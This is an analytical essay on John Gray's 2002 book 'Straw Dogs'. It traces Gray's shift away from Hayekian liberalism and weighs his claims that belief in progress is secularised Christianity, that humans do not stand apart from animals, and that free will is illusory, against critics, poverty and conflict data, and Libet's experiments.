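# John Gray's "Straw Dogs" (2002) and its attack on humanist faith in progress

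## John Gray before 2002 and the form of the book

*Straw Dogs: Thoughts on Humans and Other Animals* is a short book of philosophy by the English political philosopher John Gray. Granta published it in London in 2002. Gray argues that the modern belief in progress is left over from Christianity, that human beings are animals like any other, and that growing knowledge makes them more powerful without making them better. He calls the belief he attacks "humanism", a word he uses in his own sense. Several novelists praised the book warmly. Some reviewers found it exasperating, including some who recommended it.

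Gray was then professor of European thought at the London School of Economics, a chair he took up in 1998 after some two decades at Jesus College, Oxford. He was known as a political theorist, and what readers associated with him depended a good deal on when they had started reading him.

### From Hayek to *False Dawn*

In the 1980s Gray was among the sharpest academic defenders of the free market in Britain. His *Hayek on Liberty* (1984) is a study of Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who held that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is unspoken. Gray worked with several free-market think tanks in those years, including the Institute of Economic Affairs in London and the Cato Institute in the United States, according to *John Gray*, the novelist Will Self's profile for *The Independent*,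 which appeared with *Straw Dogs*. Gray supported Margaret Thatcher's programme, but for narrower reasons than many of his allies. The political theorist Michael Bacon writes in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2010) that Gray saw it as the only practicable response to the failures of Britain's post-war settlement and of Soviet-style planning. Gray told Self that he had liked Thatcherism's "Bolshevik aspect", its readiness to shake up the whole country, but had never shared the Thatcherites' belief that everything could change and still stay the same.

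Gray broke with the New Right, objecting, as Times Higher Education reported, that a loose collection of remedies for British troubles was "hardening into a global ideology". Privatisation could work in Britain, where the state owned less than a fifth of industry, but conditions were very different in the Soviet bloc, where the state had owned over 90 per cent of industry and farming for years. He also came to think that unrestrained markets eroded the inherited habits and institutions they depended on, and by 1995, in *Enlightenment's Wake*, he was calling the New Right's programme "a Maoism of the Right". For a while he looked to Michael Oakeshott, the conservative philosopher who distrusted any attempt to run politics from a theory. Then he decided that the free marketeers had already destroyed the things a conservative would want to keep, and he moved towards Labour.

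Gray published a short book, *Liberalism*, in 1986. For the second edition, in 1995, he kept the original text and added a new preface and a new conclusion, which announced that his position had changed. *John Gray, the gadfly of liberalism* (2008), a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo, quotes the key admission that he now thought the search for foundations for liberal practice "both futile and unnecessary".

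That admission drew on the work of Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, on whom Gray published a book in the same year. From Berlin he took value pluralism, the view that genuine human goods are many, that they conflict, and that reason has no common measure for ranking them. Liberty conflicts with equality, and liberty itself can be interpreted in rival ways. The virtues of Homer's heroes and those of the Sermon on the Mount belong to different forms of life, and there is no neutral place from which to judge between them. Berlin thought all this supported liberalism, since people who must choose among such goods need a protected space to choose in. Gray used it against liberalism, arguing that if no value outranks the rest, neither does the liberty to choose, and a liberal society is one of several decent ways of living.

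Rodríguez-Fontenla (2021), in *Pluralismo de valores, liberalismo y modus vivendi en la teoría política*, shows that Gray still counted some evils, such as violence and coercion, as bad for human beings anywhere, and thought a way of life that ignored them defective. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) he concluded from his pluralism that governments should aim at a *modus vivendi*, terms of peaceful coexistence among ways of life that will never agree. The reviewer in LSE's *A Review of John Gray's Isaiah Berlin* had already raised a problem for this kind of pluralism, asking what its defenders could say to a partisan of uncompromising virtue, who also stands for one of the incommensurable values.

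*False Dawn: The Delusions of Global Capitalism* (1998) extended the same suspicion of universal schemes to economics. Gray argued that a strong government had created Victorian England's free market, which did not arise by itself when the state withdrew and did not last. He thought a worldwide free market would need the same sort of force and would be just as unstable. According to Self, Gray by then saw the victorious free marketeers and the defeated Marxists as heirs to the same Enlightenment hope. The timing helped him, because Russia defaulted on its debt within months. Gray told Self that every new financial crisis led to another foreign edition, and there were almost 20 by 2002.

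### What changed and what persisted

Some critics see plain inconsistency in this record. Danny Postel, in The Nation's *Gray's Anatomy*, traces Gray's move from Hayek to the attack on globalisation and then to what Postel calls green antihumanism. He quotes Norman Barry, a friend of Gray's from the Thatcher years, on Gray's "philosophical promiscuity". Barry said that even then Gray "couldn't form a steady relationship with any thinker". The libertarian David Gordon, reviewing *Straw Dogs* for the Mises Institute, refers to Gray's "frequent changes of opinion". A good part of this criticism is justified. Between 1984 and 2002 Gray changed his mind about the market, about whether liberalism has foundations, about conservatism and about the Labour Party. The philosopher Jeremy Shearmur, in Policy's *Old and New Thinking*, a more sympathetic review, says that Gray worked through one justification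 of liberalism after another and rejected each.

His dislikes have been much steadier. Bacon finds a single theme in all of Gray's writings, an opposition to utopian politics, meaning projects that pursue one good for everybody, and to the assumptions about human nature that such projects need. On this reading, Gray first valued liberalism as a defence against utopian schemes and dropped it when he decided it had become one. He was already a pessimist in 1983, a year before the Hayek book, when he wrote of "an apparently inexorable drift to dissolution and barbarism", a phrase Matthew Reisz (2009) quotes in his profile of Gray, *History goes on; human beings don't change very much*. Even Postel concludes that Gray's dark view of human nature has kept him a conservative all along.

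Some of the ideas in *Straw Dogs* were in place by 1995. In *Enlightenment's Wake*, as Bacon notes, Gray described the Enlightenment's hope for a rational, unified morality as "a long shadow cast in the slow eclipse of Christian transcendental faith", and he recommended letting things be over trying to remake them. Gray had previously attacked particular doctrines, but in *Straw Dogs* he attacked the picture of the human being that he thought they all shared. He also stopped offering a remedy. *Two Faces of Liberalism* contains a modest political proposal, whereas in *John Gray in Conversation with Nick Hackworth* he said of *Straw Dogs*, "I'm definitely not proposing a new political project". Gray's suspicions persisted, but what he favoured changed from decade to decade.

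### Six chapters of fragments

The book has 246 pages and six chapters: "The Human", "The Deception", "The Vices of Morality", "The Unsaved", "Non-Progress" and "As It Is". In the first, Gray places human beings among the other animals. In the second, he challenges ideas about consciousness, the self and free will. The third is against morality, the fourth is about religion and the wish for salvation (in Christianity, the rescue of human beings from sin and death), and the fifth is about technology and history. The last is a brief plea for contemplation. Gray closes it by asking whether we could think of the aim of life "as being simply to see".

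Gray divides his chapters into short numbered pieces, some no longer than a paragraph. Anthony Campbell (2002), in *Straw Dogs*, reports that Gray invites people to read straight through or dip in at random, and that dipping works because Gray keeps returning to a few themes. Much of the book is quotation and anecdote. Self calls it a commonplace book, the old name for a personal collection of copied passages, and the writers he names range from Plato and Schopenhauer to Joseph Conrad and the science-fiction writer William Gibson.

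A piece on modern philosophy illustrates the method. Schopenhauer compared Kant to a man at a masked ball who spends the evening courting a stranger, then discovers when she unmasks that she is his wife. The wife stood for Christianity, which Kant had supposedly left behind. Gray retells the joke, says that today the wife is humanism, and so dismisses two centuries of philosophy in a few paragraphs. Elsewhere he makes his point in a single sentence, such as "Secularism is like chastity, a condition defined by what it denies", which Self admired. On page 103, Gray writes that ideas of justice are "as timeless as fashions of hats".

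This form makes the book pleasant to read but hard to check. Shearmur explains that Gray supplies guides to further reading instead of notes, and that these cover his sources for specific facts but range well beyond them. Campbell found places where Gray had picked the one theory that suited him and left out its rivals. For instance, the claim that humans hunted the mammoths to extinction is disputed, and the claim that Stone Age cave painters worked under the influence of hallucinogenic drugs is a plausible guess. Shearmur enjoyed the book enough to plan on using it with first-year students, and placed it somewhere between good dinner conversation and reading Isaiah Berlin. He also complained of "oracular pronouncements" and of questions settled by a neat turn of phrase. Keith Sutherland, in Times Higher Education's *Why morality is a sickness just for us humans* (2003), says the aphorisms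 are deliberately there to shock liberal sensibilities, and the hope is that the reader will not storm out before the second act.

Gray told Hackworth that the book was "not meant as a contribution to academic philosophy" so much as an attempt to put a view of the world before anyone who wants to read it. He knew of no reviews in academic journals. He also said it was not a missionary book, and that people could take five, ten or zero per cent of it and use that as they liked. The publisher claimed more for it. Frederic Raphael (2002), in *Choosing between snake oil and penicillin*, quotes a blurb that promised a "radical work of philosophy" and the demolition of 2,500 years of thought. Gray's disclaimer is a reasonable defence of the missing footnotes and the tone. It is a weaker defence of the arguments, because he makes definite claims about free will, Darwin and morality that philosophers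 can test whatever audience he had in mind.

### The straw dogs of the title

The title comes from Lao Tzu, traditionally credited with the founding text of Taoism: "Heaven and earth are ruthless, and treat the myriad creatures as straw dogs." The Chinese phrase translated as "ruthless", *bu ren*, means something like "not humane". Gray explains on pages 33 and 34 that in ancient Chinese rituals people offered dogs made of straw to the gods. They handled the dogs with the greatest reverence during the ceremony, then trampled on them and threw them away.

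Gray brings in the line while discussing the Gaia hypothesis, the scientist James Lovelock's proposal that living things and their surroundings together regulate the Earth to keep it habitable. Human life, Gray writes, has no more meaning for Gaia than the life of a slime mould, and humans who disturb the balance of the Earth "will be trampled on and tossed aside". Gordon takes the image as a sign of Gray's disdain for the species. That seems a little quick, because Lao Tzu's line covers all creatures and doesn't single any out for contempt. But Gray has altered it. Lao Tzu's heaven and earth are indifferent to all creatures whatever they do, while Gray's humans are trampled for disturbing the Earth's balance, so the line begins to sound like a warning. Raphael was unimpressed by the saying itself, and wondered whether it would ring so well if the sage had been named Sid Jenkins.

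### What Gray means by humanism

In the foreword, as quoted by Farnam Street, Gray calls the book "an attack on the unthinking beliefs of thinking people". His main target is humanism, which he defines on page 4: "Humanism can mean many things, but for us it means belief in progress." He says people who hold this belief expect the powers that science gives humans to let them "free themselves from the limits that frame the lives of other animals". Gray agrees that knowledge will very likely keep growing, and human power with it, but he denies that this growth sets anyone free, because the human animal stays the same.

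Most people who call themselves humanists don't mean what Gray means by the word. The blog post Whereof One Can Speak's *Straw Dogs* compares his definition with a description from Humanists UK, the British campaigning body. In that description, a humanist is roughly someone who trusts the scientific method and rejects the supernatural, who makes ethical decisions from reason, empathy and a concern for "human beings and other sentient animals", and who thinks people can give their own lives meaning by seeking happiness and helping others to find it. This is a secular ethics of welfare that makes no forecast about history and does not set humans apart from other animals. Gray, an atheist who sees no purpose in the universe, could agree with parts of it.

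The two senses of "humanist" therefore apply to different people. A nurse who expects the next century to be as bloody as the last, and goes on nursing, is a humanist in the ordinary sense but not in Gray's. A devout Christian who trusts that history is slowly improving fits Gray's definition well enough. Gray accepts this, and told Laurie Taylor in an interview for New Humanist that self-professed Christians cling to progress too. He can call the belief "the hope of nearly everybody nowadays" because his definition depends so little on belonging to a humanist movement.

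Gray runs into trouble when he switches between the senses. Shortly after the definition, he writes that Darwin showed humans to be like other animals, and that "humanists claim they are not". Postel objects that humanists welcomed Darwin from the beginning as an ally against superstition, and that Gray cites no specific humanist who says otherwise. Gray's sentence is wrong as a description of people who call themselves humanists. He can defend it only as a claim about what belief in progress implies, and that claim needs an argument.

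Taylor, himself a humanist, told Gray in person that he knew a great many liberal humanists but would be hard pushed to name one who believed in a grand narrative of progress. Gray responded by narrowing his charge. He agreed that some periods are better than others and that some reforms have done people real good. He was objecting to the belief that gains in ethics and politics can "in principle" accumulate as gains in science do, with nothing in human nature to prevent it. He thought such gains were real but would all be lost.

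This belief is much milder than the one on page 4. Far more people hold it, perhaps including Taylor's friends, which makes it harder to dismiss as superstition. It is still stronger than meliorism, the belief that effort can make life better but is not guaranteed to. A meliorist can work for a reform while expecting some later generation to undo it. For his criticism to apply to meliorist humanists, Gray would have to show that their modest hope depends on the larger one.

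## Why Gray calls belief in progress a remnant of Christianity

Gray rejects even a modest hope of lasting improvement for two reasons. He thinks people in the West believe in progress because their ancestors believed in Christian salvation. He also thinks growing knowledge gives humans more power without changing what they want or how they quarrel. These are separate arguments, though he often blurs them in *Straw Dogs*. He lays both out more patiently in a 2004 essay, *An illusion with a future*.

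### Salvation with God removed

Gray begins his historical argument in the ancient world, where he says nobody expected history to move toward a goal. Aristotle thought history grew and declined as a plant does. Hindus and Buddhists hoped to be free of time altogether, and Plato held that only eternal things were fully real. Marcus Aurelius and Epicurus also had modest hopes, assuming that only a few people would ever live the good life.

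In Gray's account, Christianity turned history into a moral drama that begins with a rebellion against God and ends with the Last Judgment, which made salvation an event in time. The Hebrew Bible already had a God who acted in history, but Gray reads it as the history of one people. Paul made it the history of all humanity and offered salvation to anyone who accepted the message. Philosophers call the belief that history has a goal teleology, and theologians call teaching about the end of the world eschatology.

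Humanists then kept Christianity's goal of salvation and its offer to everyone, but dropped God. This is a secularisation thesis, a claim that a modern secular idea is a religious idea with God removed. Gray's best evidence is Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte, the French positivists of the early nineteenth century. They expected science to take over ethics and politics and to end poverty and war. They also founded a Religion of Humanity, with priests, a liturgy and a costume that buttoned up the back so that nobody could dress without help. Marx predicted that the administration of things would replace the government of men, an idea Gray traces to Saint-Simon.

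He concludes that cultures without this inheritance would not have produced Marxism or liberal universalism. Secular humanism, he told Hackworth, "couldn't have developed in China or India or Japan". According to First Things' *Superstitious liberalism*, Gray makes the similar point in *Straw Dogs* that the theory of evolution would have caused little stir if Darwin had published it in Hindu India.

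Gray's claim is about where the idea of progress arose, so China's later conversion to communism doesn't count against it, because the Chinese imported the idea. The timing is a bigger problem for him. He dates belief in progress to about two centuries ago, when Christianity was already more than 1,700 years old. Christians had lived without the idea for nearly all of that time, so something else must have triggered it. Gray agrees, and says the modern faith came from Christianity combined with the growing power of science. But Europe is his only case of the two together, and nobody can rerun its history with a different religion to see how much Christianity contributed.

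Some historians also argue that the ancients did have an idea of progress. In *Confusion Over the Meanings of Progress*, the sociologist Robert Nisbet calls it a "fancy" that only the modern world could have conceived of it. The Roman philosopher Seneca, for example, expected later generations to know a great deal that his own did not. But Gray accepts that knowledge progresses, so this example does little to weaken his argument.

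### Löwith and Blumenberg

Gray credits the historian Norman Cohn, whose *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) describes medieval sects that expected a perfect world at any moment. The German philosopher Karl Löwith came closer to Gray's thesis in *Meaning in History* (1949). He worked backwards from Burckhardt and Marx through Hegel and Voltaire to Augustine and the Bible, and argued that modern philosophies of history had moved the Christian hope of a final fulfilment into this world.

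Löwith was more careful than Gray about what Christians had believed. Augustine did not expect earthly history to improve. He thought that empires rose and fell, and that salvation was a separate matter. Removing God from Augustine's account would therefore not leave a theory of progress, and Löwith held that modern believers in progress had distorted Christianity as well as inherited it.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked the whole approach in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He pointed out that "secularisation" had been a word for the seizure of Church property. Applying it to ideas suggests theft, he argued, so anyone who does so ought to show that the same idea passed from Christianity into secular thought. Blumenberg thought progress was a different idea, because in Christian eschatology God breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas progress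 comes from within history, through steps that people take themselves. Christians had also for centuries looked to the Last Judgment with at least as much fear as hope.

Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to other origins. Astronomers needed observations that no single lifetime could supply, so they had to think of their science as a project running across generations. In the seventeenth century, French writers quarrelled over whether moderns could equal or surpass the ancients. Such experiences gave rise to the limited idea that people working in some field can improve on their predecessors. Europeans had meanwhile learned from Christianity to ask what history as a whole was for. When the Christian answer lost credibility, modern thinkers still felt obliged to answer the question, and they extended the limited idea to all of history. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation".

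Blumenberg's account fits the dates better than Gray's because it explains why the idea of progress arrived so late. Both men think an idea suited to science was extended to all of human life, and that Christianity had something to do with it. They disagree about how much of the idea to keep, and its history cannot settle that. Blumenberg would keep a limited hope of improvement, while Gray would keep only progress in science and technology.

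### What an idea's origin can prove

On page 90 of *Straw Dogs*, Gray also calls the idea of moral laws that apply to everyone a Christian invention, and asks whether it is just "an ugly superstition". In his Mises Institute review, David Gordon replies that Gray has forgotten the Noachite laws, which Jewish tradition applies to all humanity. He adds that even if the idea did come from Christianity, that would be no point against it, an objection that can also be made to Gray's argument about progress.

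Belief in progress could have a religious origin and still be true. Kepler looked for mathematical order in the planets partly because he believed that God had put it there, but astronomers accept his laws because they describe how the planets move.

Gray has a reply, borrowed from Freud. An illusion in Freud's sense may contain some truth, but people hold it because it consoles them. If Gray can show that people believe in progress because they need meaning, they have a reason to examine their evidence more closely. That is a fair use of the history, but it only justifies asking for the evidence. Gray is also in a weak position to treat religious ancestry as a defect. He thinks the biblical story of the Fall, in which humans gain knowledge and suffer for it, is wiser than anything in Comte, and his own view of human nature descends from it.

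### Power without improvement

Gray's argument from knowledge does not depend on Christianity. Scientific knowledge accumulates because each generation starts from the results of the one before, and this lets people do more. But they have the same needs as their ancestors, and those needs conflict. People long for peace but also find violence exciting, and the goods they want clash, as Gray had learned from Isaiah Berlin. More knowledge will not end these conflicts because ignorance did not cause them. People therefore use each new power for all the purposes they already had, both kind and murderous, and they can lose what they gain in ethics and politics.

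Gray accepts technical progress. He allows that Thomas De Quincey may have been right to blame toothache for a quarter of human misery, and he calls anaesthetic dentistry "an unmixed blessing", along with clean water and flush toilets. But some of the gains he treats as technical are partly political. To supply clean water, a city needs engineering, but also taxes, inspectors and a public authority that keeps paying for the pipes. Gray also told Hackworth that some evils may be open to eradication, as smallpox was, though he expects them to return in another form. The smallpox vaccine came from science, but the campaign that eradicated the disease in the 1970s had the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

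Gray's second example is the move from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming fed more people from the same land, but Gray says on page 156 that it merely "enabled larger numbers to live poorer lives". He thinks Stone Age people were "almost certainly" better off. Gordon asks how Gray could know this, and finds only a brief reference to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who argued that hunter-gatherers worked little and wanted little. The example still illustrates well how a real increase in power can go entirely into supporting a larger population. But it is hard to reconcile with Gray's view that gains and losses recur. If he is right, farming was a change for the worse that has lasted some ten thousand years, and he needs to explain why a gain could not last as long.

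Gray's best-remembered example is the Holocaust. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he writes that pogroms are as old as Christendom, but "without railways, the telegraph and poison gas ...". This slightly overstates the role of technology, since German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews at the edges of pits, with weapons that any army of the time possessed. Still, murder across a continent did need trains and telegraphs, and a scientifically advanced country carried it out. The Holocaust therefore shows that knowledge does not make people good, but it does not rule out that something else, such as better institutions, could make them less inclined to murder.

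Gray needs a further premise here, and he supplies it in his 2004 essay, where he writes that the skills of ethics and politics "have to be learnt afresh with each new generation" and are easily lost. But each generation also has to learn physics afresh. Physics survives because books, laboratories and universities preserve it, and laws and courts do something similar for political gains. A parliament can, however, repeal a ban on torture but not a theorem, which is a good point in Gray's favour. On the other hand, he told Hackworth that science used to spring up in one place and die out, and that it is safe now because it is global. On that account, science is safe because people have spread it so widely, and the legal abolition of slavery has spread just as widely, even though slavery itself persists.

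### Inevitable, real or possible

In a review for the *Church Times*, Nick Spencer (2018) jokingly invented a "Gray-Pinker scale" for attitudes to progress, with Gray at one end and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that life has improved enormously, at the other. Believing in progress is a sign of mental illness at Gray's end, and not believing in it is one at Pinker's. A single scale doesn't separate the belief that progress is bound to happen from the belief that it has happened, or from the belief only that it can.

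Hardly anybody defends the belief that progress is inevitable, though the Marquis de Condorcet came close. He wrote his *Sketch* of human progress while hiding from the Jacobins. *On Condorcet's "Sketch"* recounts how he consoled himself with the conviction that expanding knowledge would make the world ever more just and compassionate. *Burning Laws and Strangling Kings?* (2011) finds that the Enlightenment writers Voltaire and Diderot, by contrast, preferred gradual reform and denied that reason could produce inevitable or endless progress.

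The political theorist Jacob Levy takes up this belief in *The Perils of Believing in Progress*, a lecture that Liberalism.org published in two parts in November 2026. Levy (2026) rejects the saying that the arc of the moral universe bends toward justice. He thinks injustice is a permanent part of political life, and he often hears that this view leaves people too demoralised to act. He sets up the problem without drawing on Gray, arguing mainly against Kant with Augustine as his main ally.

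In the second part, *What Progress Narratives Gain Us, and What They Cost* (2026), Levy notes that belief in inevitable progress was rarer in the Enlightenment than people often assume. Kant presented progress as something people must believe in to act morally, not as a fact. He thought the same of God and the immortality of the soul, because without these beliefs people would have to think their good actions were in vain. Levy answers that many people now make serious moral choices without believing in God or immortality, and he sees no reason why progress should be different.

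This supports Gray in one way, because Levy describes Kant as an inadvertent seculariser of Christianity, and Kant held his belief in progress alongside two openly religious beliefs. It also shows that a person can give up the belief and keep working for a more just world, which is roughly what a meliorist does.

"No one imagines progress to be inevitable", Gray wrote in 2004, and he said that his quarrel was with the belief that it is possible. He told Taylor that he rejects the idea that gains can accumulate. A 2015 essay, quoted in One Eternal Day's *lackingfaith and incapable of living* (2015), describes this as the idea that improvement is "incremental and accretive".

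To rule that out, Gray has to show more than that gains are fragile. In *Straw Dogs* he says that what one generation gains "may be lost in the next". In the essay he praises earlier thinkers for believing that it "would surely be lost in another". The second claim is much stronger, and Gray doesn't comment on the change. The fact that a gain can be lost doesn't mean it will be, and certainly doesn't mean that nobody gained anything.

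If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of losing some gain, such as a ban on torture, the chance that the ban survives twenty generations without a break is about 36 per cent. After a hundred generations it is under 1 per cent. If the risk stays the same, then, Gray is right that the gain will eventually be lost, although people may also win it back. But if the risk halves with each generation, as habits and institutions come to support the ban, the chance that it lasts indefinitely is about 90 per cent. Gray has to show that the risk does not shrink in this way. His claim that human nature never changes is meant to show this, but people with an unchanging nature can still build institutions that make some crimes harder to commit.

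Jeremy Shearmur complains in Policy that Gray weakens his case by picking immoderate versions of the ideas he opposes. Shearmur says that one can hope to improve things by piecemeal experiment, and that surely more than dentistry and plumbing can be improved. The philosopher A. C. Grayling makes a similar point in a rebuttal that Darwinian Conservatism (2011) quotes: "meliorism is not perfectibilism". Gray answers in the 2004 essay that piecemeal reformers differ from Marx only in method and share his aim of remaking the world. That may be true of some reformers, but not of someone who wants fewer children to die of measles and has no opinion about where history is heading.

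### Poverty, war and what the figures can test

Raymond Tallis, a philosopher and retired doctor, thinks the evidence refutes Gray outright. In *Fifty Shades of Black* (2018), he answers *Straw Dogs* with figures from *Factfulness*, by the Swedish physician Hans Rosling. Extreme poverty fell from 29 per cent of the world's population to 9 per cent in twenty years. Infant mortality fell from 15 per cent in 1950 to 3 per cent in 2016. Literacy rose, and deaths in battle fell. In the poorest countries, 60 per cent of girls finished primary school, while most of Rosling's audiences had guessed 20 per cent. Tallis credits these gains to the kind of piecemeal work Shearmur has in mind, and he fears that pessimism like Gray's will discourage people from continuing it.

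The long-term trend in poverty still supports Tallis. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, published in October 2026, puts extreme poverty at about 60 per cent of the world's population in 1950 and 10 per cent in 2025. In China alone, the number of extremely poor people fell from a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015. Without China and India, the improvement since 1990 is much smaller.

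Progress against extreme poverty has slowed in the last decade. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 10.1 per cent of the world, or 824 million people, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, and projects 9.8 per cent for 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with Rosling's 9 per cent, because the Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 a day to $3 in June 2025. IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* says the change added 125 million people to the count without anyone becoming poorer. But the rate on the older line was also still around 9 per cent in 2022, according to IISD, so progress had slowed by that measure too.

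In some places, progress against poverty has reversed. Extreme poverty is rising in the World Bank's region of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak government. A broader United Nations index, which also counts missed schooling and lack of clean water, rose in 2026 for the first time since its creation in 2010 and now covers 1.2 billion people, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). According to the World Bank, extreme poverty is likely to increase by 2050 if present trends continue.

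Tallis's list is most out of date on war. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of the yearly count by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. That made it the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The 2024 figure was 187,000, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). Uppsala's researchers counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since their records began in 1946. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold in a year, to about 76,500, largely because of the massacres at El Fasher in Sudan.

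Gray had given his general answer to such statistics in arguments with Pinker. In 2015 he called Pinker's figures on violence "murky", as Scientific American's *Steven Pinker, John Gray and the End of War* reports, and said they left out a vast range of casualties. In a 2018 review of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which Leiter Reports (2018) excerpts, he wrote that "these figures settle nothing", because everything depends on what they include and how people interpret them.

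This is a reasonable answer about war, where researchers have to decide which deaths to count and how far back to go, but a poor one about infant mortality. Pinker argues that everyone prefers life to death and health to sickness, and that if measures of these things go up, "that's progress". Gray cannot dismiss this as a modern prejudice, because he believes that some goods and evils are the same for the whole species. As a pluralist, he can object to combining all human goods into one score, but not to saying that fewer infant deaths are better.

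The figures refute some of what Gray writes. Tallis quotes him as calling history "a succession of catastrophes" with occasional lapses into peace, and the figures on child deaths since 1950 do not fit that description. They also count against any suggestion that reformers achieve nothing. They cannot show that people have become happier, and Tallis himself concedes that rising affluence does not necessarily make people morally better. The recent reversals confirm that gains can be lost, which few of Gray's critics denied. Neither set of figures tests his claim that all such gains will eventually be lost, because seventy-five years is too short and Gray does not say how long a gain would have to last to count as an exception.

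## Why Gray denies that humans stand apart from other animals

Gray's claim that gains in ethics and politics will always be lost depends on his view that the human animal stays the same. In *Straw Dogs* he defends that view by attacking human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ from other animals in kind and not only in degree. He begins with Darwin, then turns to a lasting self, free will and morality, which people usually cite as setting humans apart.

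### Darwin, whales and gorillas

In an extract published with Self's profile, Gray writes that nobody expects whales or gorillas to become masters of their destiny, and he asks why anyone should expect it of humans. He argues that humans came about through natural selection, as whales did, and that a species cannot be in charge of anything because it is only a collection of genes "interacting at random with each other and their shifting environments". He even writes that "Species do not exist". On this view, people who talk about the progress of mankind are talking about an abstraction.

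Keith Sutherland, in Times Higher Education, calls the line about genes an "anachronistic howler", since Darwin knew nothing of genes. That slip does the argument little harm. Gray's own reliance on species is a bigger problem. On page 7 he blames the destruction of the natural world on "an exceptionally rapacious primate", but a species cannot be rapacious if species do not exist. He could reply that this is shorthand for what a great many humans do, but that defence would also make "humanity eradicated smallpox" acceptable.

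Danny Postel objects in The Nation that humanists hailed Darwin from the start, and this is easy to support. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's public defender, argued in 1893 that societies improve ethically by combating the process that produced them. His grandson Julian, an evolutionary biologist, became the first president of the British Humanist Association. Gray answers that such people are inconsistent. Campbell (2002) reports that Gray makes this charge against the French biologist Jacques Monod, who held that humans exist by accident but thought they could now control their future. Ian Hargreaves, in New Humanist's *The life of slime mold*, reads Gray as rebuking neo-Darwinians in general for leaving room for a real choice between good and evil.

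Humanists can accept Darwin and still believe that humans have unique abilities, because a species can evolve an ability that its relatives lack. Bats fly, for example, though they descend from mammals that could not. Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, "great as it is", was one of degree. Adair Turner builds on this point in his reply to Gray, *Anti anti-humanism* (2003). Gray writes that birdsong and the scent marks of wolves are "no less forms of language" than human songs. Turner is willing to call them all language, but says Gray ignores how much more complex human language is. He points out that a sparrow in Hampshire in 2002 lived almost exactly as its ancestors did in 1002, while the people around it lived very differently from theirs. Turner adds that parliaments and treaties are as far beyond the social life of bees as cars are beyond the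 tools that some animals use.

The sparrow example shows that humans change how they live, but not that they control the change. In Gray's account, nobody chose the move to farming. He agrees that humans are unusual, since he says that only they have writing and only they need a purpose in life. His position is that these differences do not help. Darwin's theory cannot establish that, because descent from animals does not rule out foresight or planning. Whether people can plan well enough to govern themselves is a question about politics and history.

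### A succession of fragments

Gray denies that individual people are agents, just as he denies that mankind is one. People believe they are "all of one piece", he writes, but they cope with the world only because they are "a succession of fragments". According to a passage quoted on the blog How to Save the World, a human organism processes some 14 million bits of information a second, of which consciousness handles about eighteen. When we greet someone in the street, he argues, we just do it, and "there is no actor standing behind what we do".

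Jeremy Shearmur, in Policy, describes Gray's view of the self as a mixture of Buddhism and the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume looked inside himself for a self and found only a series of perceptions. Buddhists also deny a lasting self, but they hope meditation will free them from the illusion, which Gray thinks nobody can escape. He prefers the Taoist sage Chuang Tzu, who dreamed he was a butterfly and on waking could not tell whether he was a butterfly dreaming he was a man.

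Gray relies mainly on the Welsh writer Goronwy Rees, who said he had never had any sense of being a continuous person. Raphael replies that one man's breakdown proves nothing about everyone else, and that a Greek pot is not "really" a set of fragments just because archaeologists have glued many broken ones together. What "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, as with "here", but that doesn't make the speaker unreal. Raphael, who is still embarrassed by old school reports, suggests that this is a sign that character persists.

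The pot analogy begs the question a little, because it assumes that the self was once whole, which Gray doubts. He is also right that people do most things without supervising themselves. But people can keep a commitment for decades, such as paying off a twenty-five-year mortgage. Even if the self is a succession of fragments, it holds together well enough for most purposes, including political ones.

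New Humanist's *John Gray's bad faith* replies with an argument from Jean-Paul Sartre, the French existentialist. Sartre also denied that an inner person directs our behaviour, but he thought this was why we are free. An angry man sees his opponent's face as something to punch. If he then notices what he is doing, he has to decide whether to go on with it. An inner director, formed by biology and upbringing, would only interfere with that choice. Gray's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, even if one rejects parts of Sartre's account of freedom.

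### Free will and Libet's clock

Gray argues briefly against free will on pages 65 and 66. He says we are free only if we are the source of our acts. But chance and necessity made us what we are, and nobody chooses what they are born as, so he concludes that we "cannot be responsible for what we do".

In his Mises Institute review, David Gordon replies that people who believe in free will think our choices are free, not that we chose our characteristics. He did not create his own brain, arms and legs, but he doesn't see why that should excuse him from responsibility for what he does with them. This is a fair reply to Gray's wording, but the philosopher Galen Strawson has a tighter version of the argument. People act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their acts, they would have to be responsible for the way they are. To have chosen that, they would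 have needed an earlier character to choose with, and so on without end. Gordon's character, unlike his arms and legs, determines what he chooses. Many philosophers reply that people can be responsible without having created themselves, as long as they act on their own reasons and can respond to better ones.

Gray also appeals to neuroscience. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. When people moved spontaneously, the build-up began on average about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they reported feeling the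 urge only about 200 milliseconds before. The brain seemed to have started preparing the movement about a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting to move.

Libet thought people still had time to veto a movement, so he did not conclude that free will was an illusion. In 2016 a team in Berlin found that people could cancel a movement after the build-up of brain activity had begun, until about 200 milliseconds before moving.

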